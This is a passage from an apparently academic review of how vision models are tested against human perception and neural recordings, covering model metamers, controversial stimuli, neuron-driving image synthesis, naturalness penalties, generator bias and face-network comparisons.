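Feather and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Metamers from the final layers of four networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise, and neither were those from networks trained on pictures with altered textures. A failed search was not the cause either, because the matched activity usually correlated with the original at close to 1. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

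Adversarial training helped more, making metamers easier to recognise in every comparison of vision models, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training on images with random alterations of the same size did not help. Resistance to adversarial images doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, its correlation with how well people recognised the metamers was only 0.31, which was not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but the one that removes fine detail before shrinking its internal maps had much more recognisable metamers.

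These results were hard to predict from the networks' neural prediction scores. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score's neural benchmark when the experiments began. Across 26 vision networks, the benchmark scores for four visual areas did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers.

### What other networks recognised

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Much of a network's invariance must therefore be specific to that network rather than required for recognising objects. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, people's recognition of the metamers correlated strongly with other networks' recognition of them. An evaluator can therefore screen a new model by testing its metamers on other networks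 before recruiting human participants.

People might have individual quirks of the same kind, but nobody can test this by running the search on a human brain. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the networks' quirks, so recognition doesn't depend on having them. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that people could lack such quirks.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to cancel out the quirks of individual networks by matching several at once. Their search cycles through the networks, taking ten steps for each. With sets of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, late-layer metamers stayed recognisable. Other networks classified about 42% of them correctly, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Sets of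 ordinary vision transformers did worse. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them.

Each added network also limits how far the search can depart from the photograph, which makes recognition easier. The result supports the idea that networks share useful information but differ in which other information they ignore. It doesn't make any one network a better model of people, and Lukas and colleagues ran no controlled experiment with human observers.

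### Harder searches and stricter comparisons

A search that starts from noise finds some of a model's metamers, but not necessarily those that people would find hardest to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searches for extreme cases. Its method keeps the response of one unit, such as the output for "cup", close to its response to a reference image, while making the activity in an earlier layer as different as possible from what the reference produces.

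Twenty-five people and several networks sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. When the search made the images differ in their pixels, those from an adversarially trained ResNet50 were easier to recognise than those from a standard one, in line with the 2023 results. When it made them differ in a deep layer's activity instead, the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the advantage shrank. Adversarial training may have made the network more like people in the pixel changes it tolerates, but not in its more abstract invariances. However, matching one unit is a looser requirement than matching a whole layer, and even that match was approximate, with the unit's response falling by 34% on average in the pixel-level searches.

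For models of early vision, researchers can use the stricter traditional test, in which people look for any difference. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, tested two models that average an image over windows that grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze. One model averages brightness, and the other also averages the strength of coarse and fine patterns at four orientations. For each model, the team looked for the largest windows at which people could not tell its metamers apart. The brightness model's windows had to be about a quarter of the size of the second model's.

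The limit was lower when people compared a generated image with the original photograph than when they compared two generated images. People can't tell one sample of white noise from another, so two images that started as noise may look alike even if neither looks like the photograph. Starting the search from other photographs made pairs of generated images easier to tell apart, but didn't lower the limit for comparisons with the original. An evaluator who only compares images that started from noise with each other could therefore pass a model that would fail if its images were compared with the photograph.

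### Matching predicted brain responses

An evaluator can also generate stimuli by matching the brain responses that a model predicts, instead of the activity of its units. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, did this for V1 and hV4, the human counterpart of V4. They used 80 image-classification networks from 15 families of related designs, such as VGG, ResNet and ViT. For each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and each brain area, they fitted a readout from every network to the recorded responses, which gave 1,280 fitted models.

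For a photograph x₀ and a family F, the search looks for one image x that every model in the family treats like the photograph. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it minimises

$$L_F(x)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{m\in F}\frac{\lVert f_m(x)-f_m(x_0)\rVert^2}{\lVert f_m(x_0)\rVert^2}$$

where f_m(x) is the list of responses that model m predicts across the area's voxels, and |F| is the number of models in the family. Ono and colleagues started from noise, took 800 steps per image and generated 9,000 metamers using the models of three people. They then ran each metamer through the models of all 15 families.

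They scored the mismatch on a scale where 0 means identical predicted responses and 1 is the average squared difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs. The mean was 0.09 within the family that generated the image and 0.41 in other families, so the match transferred only in part. The square root of 0.41 is about 0.64, which means that in other families a metamer was still about 64% as far from its photograph as an unrelated photograph would be.

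When Ono and colleagues kept the images but switched to models fitted to a different person, the pattern of transfer between families remained similar, correlating with the original at 0.87 on average. Transfer depended on direction. For hV4 in one person, VGG's metamers worked relatively well in other families, but other families' metamers worked less well in VGG. MobileNet showed the reverse. These general tendencies explained most of the variation, although knowing the pair of families reduced the error in predicting transfer for new photographs by a further 6.4%.

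Some of these differences may come from the method. Families contained from one to 15 models, and an image that has to satisfy more models may transfer better for that reason alone. More importantly, nobody scanned people while they looked at the metamers. The fitted models' predictions correlated only moderately with real responses to new photographs (medians of 0.29 to 0.48 in V1 and 0.24 to 0.42 in hV4), so two images might produce different responses in the brain even if every family predicts the same response to both.

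### The image that should drive a neuron most

The search for a strongest-response image also starts from a fitted model. The experimenter records a neuron's responses to photographs, fits a readout from a network's features, and then holds the whole model fixed. Starting from noise, the algorithm changes the pixels to raise the predicted response until it stops rising. The experimenter shows the finished image to the same animal and records the neuron again. The objective is

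$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[f_i(x)-\beta\,\bar f_{\text{others}}(x)\right]$$

where f_i is the predicted response of the target neuron and the second term is the average prediction for other neurons. With β set to 0, the search cares only about the target. Suppose one image should drive the target at 50 spikes per second and its neighbours at 45, and another should drive them at 40 and 10. The first image wins if β is 0. If β is 1, the second wins by 30 to 5, because it singles out the target.

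Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tested such images on V4 in monkeys. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which reuses the recordings, describes the set-up. The 2019 team recorded from three monkeys and built a model of each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet. The natural-style images were 640 grey pictures of rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds, each shown at least 31 times.

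The generated images raised firing at the targeted sites above naturally occurring levels, as the models predicted. Bashivan and colleagues also controlled groups of V4 sites more independently than anyone had before, though they say this control is not yet perfect. These results are stronger evidence for the models than a good score on new photographs, because the models had to predict responses outside the range that natural images had produced.

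A generated image that beats natural images is more impressive when the experimenter has tried more of them. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, estimated that a typical recording experiment, which uses between 100 and 10,000 photographs, usually misses the most effective ones. They based this estimate on network units, which they could test on all 1.4 million images in a large collection.

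Their own method, XDream, needs no model of the neuron. An image generator turns lists of numbers into pictures, and each picture is scored by the neuron's response to it. An evolutionary search then makes the next batch from the lists that scored highest. In one test on a network unit, 500 batches of 20 pictures raised the response to 72, while the best of the 1.4 million photographs reached 41. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports similar searches guided by living neurons in V1, V4 and a higher visual area of monkeys. The result of such a search is useful for testing a model. If the search finds a picture that drives a neuron at 80 spikes per second and the model's best image drives it at only 50, the model has missed something the neuron responds to.

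Even with a good model, the recorded response will usually fall short of the prediction, because the search favours images whose responses the model overestimates. Suppose the best photograph produced 40 spikes per second, the model predicts 60 for its generated image, and the recorded response is 50. The generated image drives the neuron better than any photograph shown, but the gain is half what the model predicted.

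### Similar predictions, different control

Recording responses to generated images can distinguish models whose ordinary prediction scores are similar. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, a Vision Sciences Society abstract, compares a ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. Both predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to generate images intended to raise or lower a neuron's firing by specific amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The adversarially trained model's images reliably changed firing as predicted, and the two models differed dramatically in how well their images controlled it.

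*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) combines the search for a strong response with the logic of metamers by generating images that differ from a mouse neuron's strongest-response image but should drive the neuron about as well. The controls were versions of the strongest-response image altered in random directions but kept closer to it, pixel by pixel, than the generated images were. In living mice, the controls produced only 55% of the response that the generated images did. The generated images therefore worked because of the particular changes made, not because they stayed close to the strongest-response image. The average effect was large, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant in only about a fifth of individual neurons.

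### Confirmed in a brain or only in a model

TRIBE v2 is a Meta model that predicts people's brain scans from film, sound and language. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) generated still images for seven visual areas using only the model's visual input. They optimized each image to raise the predicted response in the target area and lower it elsewhere, as in the formula above with β set to 1, and added a mild penalty on the strength of the image's patterns. They ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starts.

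For the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds more to faces than to other objects, these were the predictions:

| Image | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimised image was about four times that to the photograph. Eyes, noses or mouths appeared in the images from all five starts, although the model was given no explicit information that this area responds to faces. The images for V1 contained small edges, which V1 is also known to respond to strongly. So TRIBE v2 has learned some real facts about the brain from its training data. It was less precise about neighbouring areas. For example, the image optimised for V3 had a higher predicted response in V4 than in V3.

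The fourfold increase is much weaker evidence than the V4 recordings, because nobody scanned a person looking at the image. The increase was in the response of the same model that the search had optimised the image for, so it is mainly evidence that the search worked. Bladon and Bent compared the image with one photograph and one drawing, and they suggest that its high score comes from peculiarities of the model. They also judged the images by eye, and replaced one of the face images in their main figure with the clearest face they had produced.

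A study can call its method a closed loop without recording any new responses from a brain. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used a digital twin, a network fitted to recordings from monkey neurons, to pick the photographs that should excite each neuron most. A language model described what these photographs had in common, an image generator drew new pictures from the description, and the same twin predicted the neuron's response to them. For 96% of V4 neurons, the predicted response to the new pictures exceeded the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. The descriptions therefore summarise the twin well. But if the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron prefers red, the description will mention red and the twin will still predict strong responses to the new pictures. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area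 V4*, by contrast, tested its generated images on living neurons.

Checking an image on a different model is a better test than checking it again on the model that generated it, because a different model can expose the first one's quirks, as it did with the metamers of Feather and colleagues. But models trained on the same photographs, or fitted to the same scans, may share mistakes, so they could agree about an image and all be wrong about how the brain responds to it.

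### What a pass or a failure means

If people can't recognise the metamers from a model's late layer, and the search really matched that layer, the model is wrong as an account of how people recognise objects. But the brain may still contain the layer's features. Feather and colleagues give an example from hearing. There is good evidence that people use the average statistics of a sound over time, yet matching only those statistics makes speech unintelligible, so people must also use other information. The brain might also keep information about pose and lighting that the network discards, and represent it separately from an object's identity.

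Passing the metamer test proves little without other tests. A model that copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamer would be the original photograph. The evaluator should also check that the model can do the task and predict people's errors. Measuring how far the metamers are from their originals helps too, since recognisable metamers that look very different are stronger evidence than near-copies. One search finds only some of the metamers, so if a model passes, the evaluator should also search for extreme cases.

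If a generated image drives a neuron as strongly as the model predicted, the model has captured at least one combination of features that excites that neuron. Other combinations might excite it just as strongly, and the neuron might compute its response differently from the model. The result also doesn't show what the animal sees or how the neuron contributes to its behaviour.

If the neuron barely responds, the problem may be in the network's features, the readout or the recording. An electrode can shift overnight and pick up different neurons. The experimenter can check for this by showing some of the original photographs again in the second session. If the responses to these have changed, the experiment has to start again with a newly fitted model; otherwise, the model's prediction was wrong.

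## Deciding how natural generated stimuli should be

An algorithm that can change every pixel freely often produces images that look like noise to people. Restricting the search can make the images look more natural, but it may also exclude the images on which the models disagree most.

### From free pixels to real photographs

If the search can change every pixel freely, it covers every possible image, so no other method can find a larger disagreement between models, provided the search is good enough. The results don't have to look strange because, as Golan and colleagues point out, the search will move towards familiar kinds of image if the models differ mainly on those. In practice, standard networks often disagree most on patterns that mean nothing to people, and many model metamers are unrecognisable too. An experiment that uses such images may end up measuring how people guess.

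A smoothness penalty removes some of the noise. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) lists this penalty among several that researchers had designed by hand, including blurring and small random shifts of the image. The search can still find large disagreements about coarse shapes, but not about fine grain. That may favour a model that ignores fine detail, even though natural textures such as fur and grass have plenty of it. Smooth images also aren't necessarily natural, since even a plain grey square has a total variation of zero.

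Making only small changes to a photograph keeps the image close to something real, but it limits how much two models can be made to disagree. For very small changes, the disagreement grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, so two models that both confidently label a photograph a dog may never differ on the label. The principal distortions of Feather and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how sensitive the models are to image changes instead of comparing their labels, but the results apply only near the chosen photographs. Limiting pixel changes can also fail to preserve what people see. Golan and colleagues mention experiments in which a person changed what an image showed while staying within such a limit.

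If the pictures come from an image generator, the search adjusts the generator's input numbers, called a latent code, instead of the pixels. BigGAN, a widely used generator, has a code of 256 numbers, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The search can find any disagreement that occurs among the pictures the generator can produce, but the generator's biases may affect the result. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a search that generates 100 BigGAN images in each of 1,000 categories, keeps the categories with the best predicted brain responses, and then adjusts the rest of the code. If none of the 1,000 categories suits a brain area, this search can't add another. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) edits the codes directly, without a separate search for each image, and reports more realistic images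 than a recent competing method produced.

The strictest option is to select real photographs from a large pool. *I Am Going MAD* did this for eleven classifiers, measuring disagreement by the distance between two labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, so two models disagree less if they name different breeds of dog than if one says dog and the other says truck. The pool limits how much disagreement the evaluator can find. If one photograph in 10,000 separates two models well, a pool of a million contains about 100 such photographs, and these may be unusual, perhaps badly lit or crowded.

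### Setting the weight on naturalness

The evaluator can express the trade-off as a single objective for the search to maximise:

$$J(x)=D(x)-\lambda U(x)$$

Here D is the diagnostic value of image x, such as its expected information gain, and U is its unnaturalness. The weight λ sets how much diagnostic value the evaluator will give up for a more natural image. With invented values for three images, the objective comes out as follows:

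| | D | U | J if λ = 0.2 | J if λ = 1 | J if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like pattern | 0.90 | 0.80 | **0.74** | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Image from a generator | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.64 | **0.40** | 0.10 |
| Real photograph | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The pattern is best when the weight is below 0.4, the generated image between 0.4 and about 1.33, and the photograph above that. No weight is obviously correct, so it makes sense to run the experiment with images from at least two weight settings. If the same model matches people best at each setting, the choice of weight matters less.

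An evaluator who caps unnaturalness can select images that would not be selected at any weight. Suppose a slightly altered photograph has a D of 0.48 and a U of 0.15. At every weight, some other image scores higher, but the photograph wins if the evaluator asks for the most diagnostic image with a U of at most 0.2.

Measuring U is harder than weighting it. One imperfect measure comes from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. A model's error in removing noise from an image roughly indicates how improbable the image is, given what the model has learned. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compared errors of this kind from 25 image and video generators with people's ratings of naturalness. The raw error depended mostly on an image's content and complexity. Removing a shadow could lower it, even though the scene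 became less natural.

Comparing two versions of the same picture worked much better. Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in photographs of faces, and rearranged parts of rendered scenes so that shadows, reflections or lighting no longer matched. Among the generators, the correlation between the increase in error and the drop in people's ratings was as high as 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. However, these alterations only moved existing parts around. An optimised image is a harder case, because the search might find changes that lower the generator's error but still look odd to people. The measure also needs an original for comparison, so it suits altered photographs better than images that started as noise.

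### Whether strange images are a fair test

A critic may object that people hardly ever see patterns like these. A network might fail on all of them and still explain how people recognise a cup on a table, so its failure would not be evidence about ordinary perception.

Golan and colleagues reply with an example. If owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, a network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by the traces each camera leaves in the image. Its labels would match people's on nearly all such photographs, even though it used a cue people ignore. The evaluator has to use images outside the usual range to expose the difference.

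Unfamiliar images help test a model's inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that determine how it extends what it has learned to new cases. Many large networks can learn to reproduce people's labels for ordinary photographs, so success there reveals little about their assumptions. On an unfamiliar image, two networks with the same training can give different answers, and a network will match people consistently only if it generalises as they do.

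This is a good reply when the claim is about how recognition works. If the claim is only that a model predicts responses to everyday photographs, the critic is right. Golan and colleagues agree that natural images will always be a necessary test.

The reply also depends on people responding reliably. Suppose people must choose one of ten digits for a meaningless pattern and they guess, giving each digit 10% of the answers. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% will match them perfectly, even if it shares none of their assumptions about digits. But people can respond reliably even to an image they don't recognise. If they may answer "no digit" and nearly all of them do, that is clear evidence against a network that confidently detects a 7.

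The face experiments of Guo and colleagues weaken the objection further. Within each kind of face, optimised pairs generally ranked the networks in much the same order as random pairs did, but with larger differences between them. All the networks also fell well short of the noise ceiling, so unreliable answers can't explain their errors. In the earlier digit experiments, however, the best model overall did poorly on ordinary digits. One possible reason for the difference is that the digit search could produce anything, whereas the face search was restricted to faces.

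### Digits that people read differently

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked for digits that people would read in different ways. They searched near networks' perceptual boundaries, where a small change in the image switches the network's answer from one digit to another. To keep the images natural, they used a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits and corrected its output at each of 50 steps:

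$$x_{t-1}=\text{denoise}(x_t)-\gamma\nabla\ell(x_t)$$

The denoising makes the image more like a real digit, and a correction of strength γ lowers a loss ℓ. In one version, the loss was lowest when a single network assigned equal probability to 3 and 7. In another, it was lowest when two networks confidently classified the same image differently, one as a 3 and the other as a 7. The team used five classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a vision transformer.

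Wei and colleagues also measured whether the images looked like digits at all. They recruited 400 people to judge 20,000 generated images and trained a small network on the results to predict how many people would accept an image as a digit. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's judgments. They then added the network's score to the search and discarded images that scored below 0.5.

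In the main experiment, 400 people each named the digit in 500 images. After Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people for poor accuracy on check trials, 116,715 responses to 19,943 images remained. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two digits the search had targeted. People disagreed to some extent about more than half of the images, and they tended to take longer to respond to images that caused more disagreement. Some pairs of digits were much easier to blend than others. More than 35% of the images that combined a 4 with a 9 divided people between the two targets, compared with less than 3% of those that combined a 7 with an 8.

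However, "divided" is a weak description because only 10% of the answers had to go to the less popular target. With about six answers per image, one person choosing that target was enough.

The results give mixed support to the idea that networks and people share perceptual boundaries. The searches produced ambiguous digits, but one network's uncertainty about an image correlated with people's at only 0.08. After the team trained this network on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. Fitting a separate copy of the network to each person raised accuracy by about another five percentage points, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people.

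Wei and colleagues then tried to shift two people's answers in opposite directions. Eighteen new participants formed 18 pairs, with each person in two of them. Each participant judged about 500 images, and the team fitted a network to their answers. For each pair, the team then generated about 180 images intended to make the two people see different digits.

The two people gave different target answers only about 3 percentage points more often than they had with the first set of images. Among these disagreements, the share in which each person gave the predicted answer rose by about 12 points. The second result is more interesting, because random disagreements would go in the predicted direction only half the time. It suggests that people differ in stable ways that a model can learn.

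### Steering neurons with small changes

A change that is hard to see can still have a large effect on neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, altered photographs to produce chosen patterns of activity in the inferior temporal cortex of three monkeys. Each of their six experiments took two days:

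1. On the first day, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs, showing each one twice. They typically used about ten recording sites, each picking up several neurons.
2. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the responses. They then used it to alter new photographs, typically in 5,000 small steps, so that its predicted responses moved in the chosen direction and changed little in any other.
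3. On the second day, they showed the original and altered photographs in random order, typically 40 times each.

Gaziv and colleagues scored the result by splitting the change in activity into an intended part and a side effect. If the goal is to excite only the first of two sites, and their responses rise by 3 and 1, the intended part is 3 and the side effect is 1. With more sites, they scaled the side effect to keep its size comparable. They measured changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images, so about 4σ covers a site's normal range.

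Four of the experiments each used ten target patterns and 50 photographs. The intended change averaged 2.7σ. Across the tests, it was about 2.6 times as large as the side effect for single photographs. This ratio rose to 4.9 after averaging over photographs, because side effects in different directions partly cancelled. In a simpler test with a single target, a site that fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones.

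The method also worked on sequences of crops from 12 smartphone photographs, which imitated an animal looking around. The average change was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ in the standard procedure.

The model predicted fairly well which patterns would be easiest to produce, but it overestimated the size of the changes. Errors in fitting the readout can cause a large shortfall on their own, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the network's features are wrong. When the team replaced the monkey's neurons with simulated ones taken from the same network, the ratio of intended change to side effect was still a fifth of the predicted value, even with far more data for the fit.

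The study shows that how unnatural an image is can depend heavily on the measure. The altered photographs were very close to natural ones in pixel distance, but highly unnatural by the brain's response, because they drove the neurons into states that natural images rarely produce. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, though they judged this by looking at the images and ran no perceptual test.

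### The image generator's own bias

An image generator is a trained model, so its pictures reflect its training data, its design and the way researchers use it. In *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion*, Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2025) made a set of 108 object scenes. They warn that these scenes vary less than real ones in lighting, context and layout. Their choice of prompts was part of the cause. To generate a fish, for example, they requested an "award-winning marine photo" with the fish in the centre.

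The team also had to replace 12.4% of the images in its graded series because of visible faults. Animals had the most faults, and giraffes were the worst, often with the wrong number of legs. If a model did worse on generated animals than on generated plants, the generator's errors might be the cause.

A generator can also bias the comparison towards one of the candidate models. This bias is hard to detect from a single set of images, because they all come from the same generator. Repeating the test with a second generator, preferably one with a different design and training data, can reveal it.

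Guo and colleagues did this with 864 people. On optimised pairs of Basel heads turned to different angles, the best two networks were one that had learned inverse rendering from Basel faces and one that had learned to reconstruct real photographs of faces. On optimised pairs from StyleGAN3, the best two had learned to identify people or objects in real photographs. The team might have concluded that human face perception depends on learning how images arise if it had used only Basel faces, or on learning to tell people and things apart if it had used only StyleGAN3.

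The model ranking changed with the second generator, so the result depended on the stimuli, but the reason is unclear. As in the 2022 face study, the inverse-rendering network may have benefited from training on Basel faces. StyleGAN3 faces also vary more in background and lighting, so the change in ranking may reflect this variety as well as the generator's bias.

Searches guided by living neurons can go wrong in the same way. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports 154 sessions in which a monkey's neurons guided two searches at once. One used BigGAN, which nearly always draws objects. The other used DeePSim, which mostly draws textures and can reproduce a wider range of images. A search succeeded if it clearly raised the neurons' firing rate:

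| Brain area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that V1 neurons can't guide such a search. In the inferior temporal cortex, both generators worked about equally well, but their pictures looked very different. For one site, BigGAN produced a bird on grass and DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and both drove the neurons about equally. The bird's neck had a similar curve, so the site probably responded to the curve, and the rest of the bird came from BigGAN's tendency to generate whole objects.

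### Checking that people respond reliably

Before using generated images to compare models, the evaluator should show them to a pilot group and measure how well people agree. If two people's ratings correlate at r across the images, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n people:

$$R=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

When r is 0.2, averaging six people gives a reliability of 0.60, and averaging 25 gives 0.86. Gaziv and colleagues accepted recording sites whose responses to single presentations correlated at 0.3, but averaging 40 presentations raises the reliability to about 0.94.

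Low agreement between people can mean that they are guessing or that they see the image differently. To find out which, the evaluator can show some images to the same people again on another day. If people repeat their answers, they see the image differently, and a model should be able to explain those differences. If their answers change, the image is a poor test of any model that predicts one definite answer.

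High agreement can also be misleading, because people who can't make out a digit might all choose 0 if the pattern is roundish. Allowing the answer "none" reduces this problem, and adding scrambled versions of the images shows which answers people give by default. Check trials with ordinary digits identify people who aren't paying attention, but someone can pass them all and still guess on every generated image.

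Before seeing any model's score, the evaluator should decide how reliable an image has to be, and apply the same rule to every pair of models. Dropping images after seeing the scores could remove the ones on which a favoured model fails. The evaluator should also report how many images the rule removed for each pair. If it removes most of a pair's images, the evaluator should give naturalness more weight, generate new images for that pair and rerun the pilot.

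## Reading results that differ between kinds of stimulus

In their face study, Guo and colleagues tested the same six networks on six kinds of stimulus set, so their results show how far a ranking can depend on the choice of images. The best networks changed when the faces came from a different generator.

### Six networks and 72 sets of faces

All six networks use the VGG-16 architecture but had different training:

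| Short name | Training task | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Photo identifier | Name the person | Photographs of 8,631 real people |
| Basel identifier | Name the person | Basel faces of 8,631 invented people |
| Photo autoencoder | Compress an image into 500 numbers and redraw it | The same photographs of real people |
| Basel autoencoder | Compress an image into 500 numbers and redraw it | 3.3 million Basel faces |
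| Inverse renderer | Work out shape, skin texture, expression, pose and lighting | The same 3.3 million Basel faces |
| Object network | Name the object | Photographs of 1,000 kinds of object |

The team used three kinds of face: Basel heads seen from the front, Basel heads with the two faces in each pair turned 45 degrees apart, and photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3. For each kind, it made 12 sets by random sampling and 12 controversial sets by optimising each set as a whole. Each controversial set started from the same random seed as one of the random sets, so any difference between the paired sets should come from the optimisation.

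Twelve people judged each of the 72 sets, for a total of 864 people. Each person ranked six pairs of faces per trial and saw each of 12 trials twice. Another 253 people (23% of participants) failed at least one check on their practice trial, consistency or speed.

The team generated 36 controversial sets of each kind, excluded those with visible faults or unnatural faces, and kept the 12 that did best in simulated model recovery. The team did not use human responses to choose the sets, so the choice could not favour whichever network matched people best. But the selected sets probably separate the networks more than an average controversial set would.

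In each trial, the researchers correlated a network's ranking with one person's, using the layer that best predicted the other 11 people who saw the same set. They then applied the Fisher transformation to each correlation r:

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Fisher's z-transformation stretches the correlation scale near 1. Raising a correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.14 to z, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.37.

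The next table shows how far each network's average z fell below the lower bound of the noise ceiling, so smaller numbers are better.

| | Frontal, random | Frontal, controversial | Turned, random | Turned, controversial | Photorealistic, random | Photorealistic, controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse renderer | 0.158 | 0.246 | 0.501 | 0.476 | 0.593 | 0.813 |
| Photo identifier | 0.147 | 0.292 | 0.601 | 0.723 | 0.420 | 0.572 |
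| Object network | 0.202 | 0.275 | 0.535 | 0.609 | 0.534 | 0.523 |
| Photo autoencoder | 0.140 | 0.277 | 0.507 | 0.471 | 0.707 | 0.837 |
| Basel identifier | 0.185 | 0.377 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.697 | 0.726 |
| Basel autoencoder | 0.189 | 0.501 | 0.568 | 0.791 | 0.716 | 0.800 |
| Significant differences, out of 15 pairs of networks | 0 | 9 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

### From frontal heads to photorealistic faces

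Random frontal heads did not separate any of the networks. With controversial heads, the Basel identifier and the Basel autoencoder did worse than the other four, which were still too close to separate. The inverse renderer had the best average, 0.131 ahead of the Basel identifier and 0.255 ahead of the Basel autoencoder.

In the 2022 study by Golan and colleagues, the inverse renderer significantly outperformed all five other models on controversial frontal heads. In the newer study, with 144 people and 12 sets, it scored only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the next three networks, and these differences were not significant.

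When the heads were turned, even randomly sampled stimuli separated seven pairs of networks. The inverse renderer, the Basel identifier and the photo autoencoder performed almost equally well, ahead of the other networks. The task also became much harder for all the networks, and even the best one's gap to the ceiling grew from 0.140 to 0.501. Controversial stimuli with turned heads separated every pair except the top two networks, the photo autoencoder and the inverse renderer.

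The ranking changed with photorealistic faces. In the random sets, the photo identifier significantly beat all five other networks, by margins from 0.114 over the object network to 0.296 over the Basel autoencoder. In the controversial sets, the object network was slightly but not significantly ahead of the photo identifier, and both were well ahead of the rest. The photo autoencoder, which had been joint first on turned Basel heads, came last.

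The layer that best matched people also varied with the kind of face. Middle layers matched best on frontal heads, while late layers did so on photorealistic faces in the two leading networks. On turned heads, some networks did best with early layers and others with late ones. So a network that did well on two kinds of face may have used different features for each. An evaluator who wants to claim that the same features explain both results should repeat the comparison with the layer fixed in advance.

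### Larger differences or a different winner

Optimising the stimuli mostly enlarged existing differences between networks. The gap between the best and worst networks grew from 0.062 to 0.255 on frontal heads and from 0.100 to 0.320 on turned heads. On photorealistic faces it barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.314, and the number of significant differences fell by one. The random photorealistic faces may already have varied enough to separate the networks. The search also had to keep a face detector's confidence high for each image, which may have limited the disagreements it could find.

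In Guo and colleagues' results, the order of the networks within each kind of face mostly stayed the same, with one significant reversal. The inverse renderer beat the Basel identifier by 0.104 on random photorealistic faces but lost to it by 0.088 on controversial ones. The photo identifier's clear lead over the object network also disappeared. An evaluator therefore can't assume that controversial stimuli will give the same ranking as random ones.

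Changing the kind of face had a much larger effect on which network did best. Testing more sets of controversial turned heads would have given a more precise estimate of the inverse renderer's lead over the photo identifier, but could not have shown that the inverse renderer came fifth on controversial photorealistic faces.

Searching for stimuli on which models disagree tends to lower the scores of the models it targets, so a larger gap to the ceiling on controversial stimuli does not mean that a model is worse than it seemed. Golan and colleagues recommend using accuracy on these stimuli to compare models, not to measure how good a model is in absolute terms. An absolute measure requires the random sets, and even then the results apply only to the kind of face sampled.

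In brain data, too, the model that predicts best can change with the kind of stimulus. Gifford and colleagues found such reversals between photographs and synthetic images. They also describe an analysis by St-Yves and others, which used the same synthetic images to compare models with and without a hierarchy of visual stages. The models without a hierarchy predicted the responses best, although the difference had been much less apparent on photographs.

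Even the similarity between two models depends on the images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective is a crucial factor in how consistent this similarity is across datasets. Agreement between two models on one set of photographs is not a good reason to drop one before testing on a different set.

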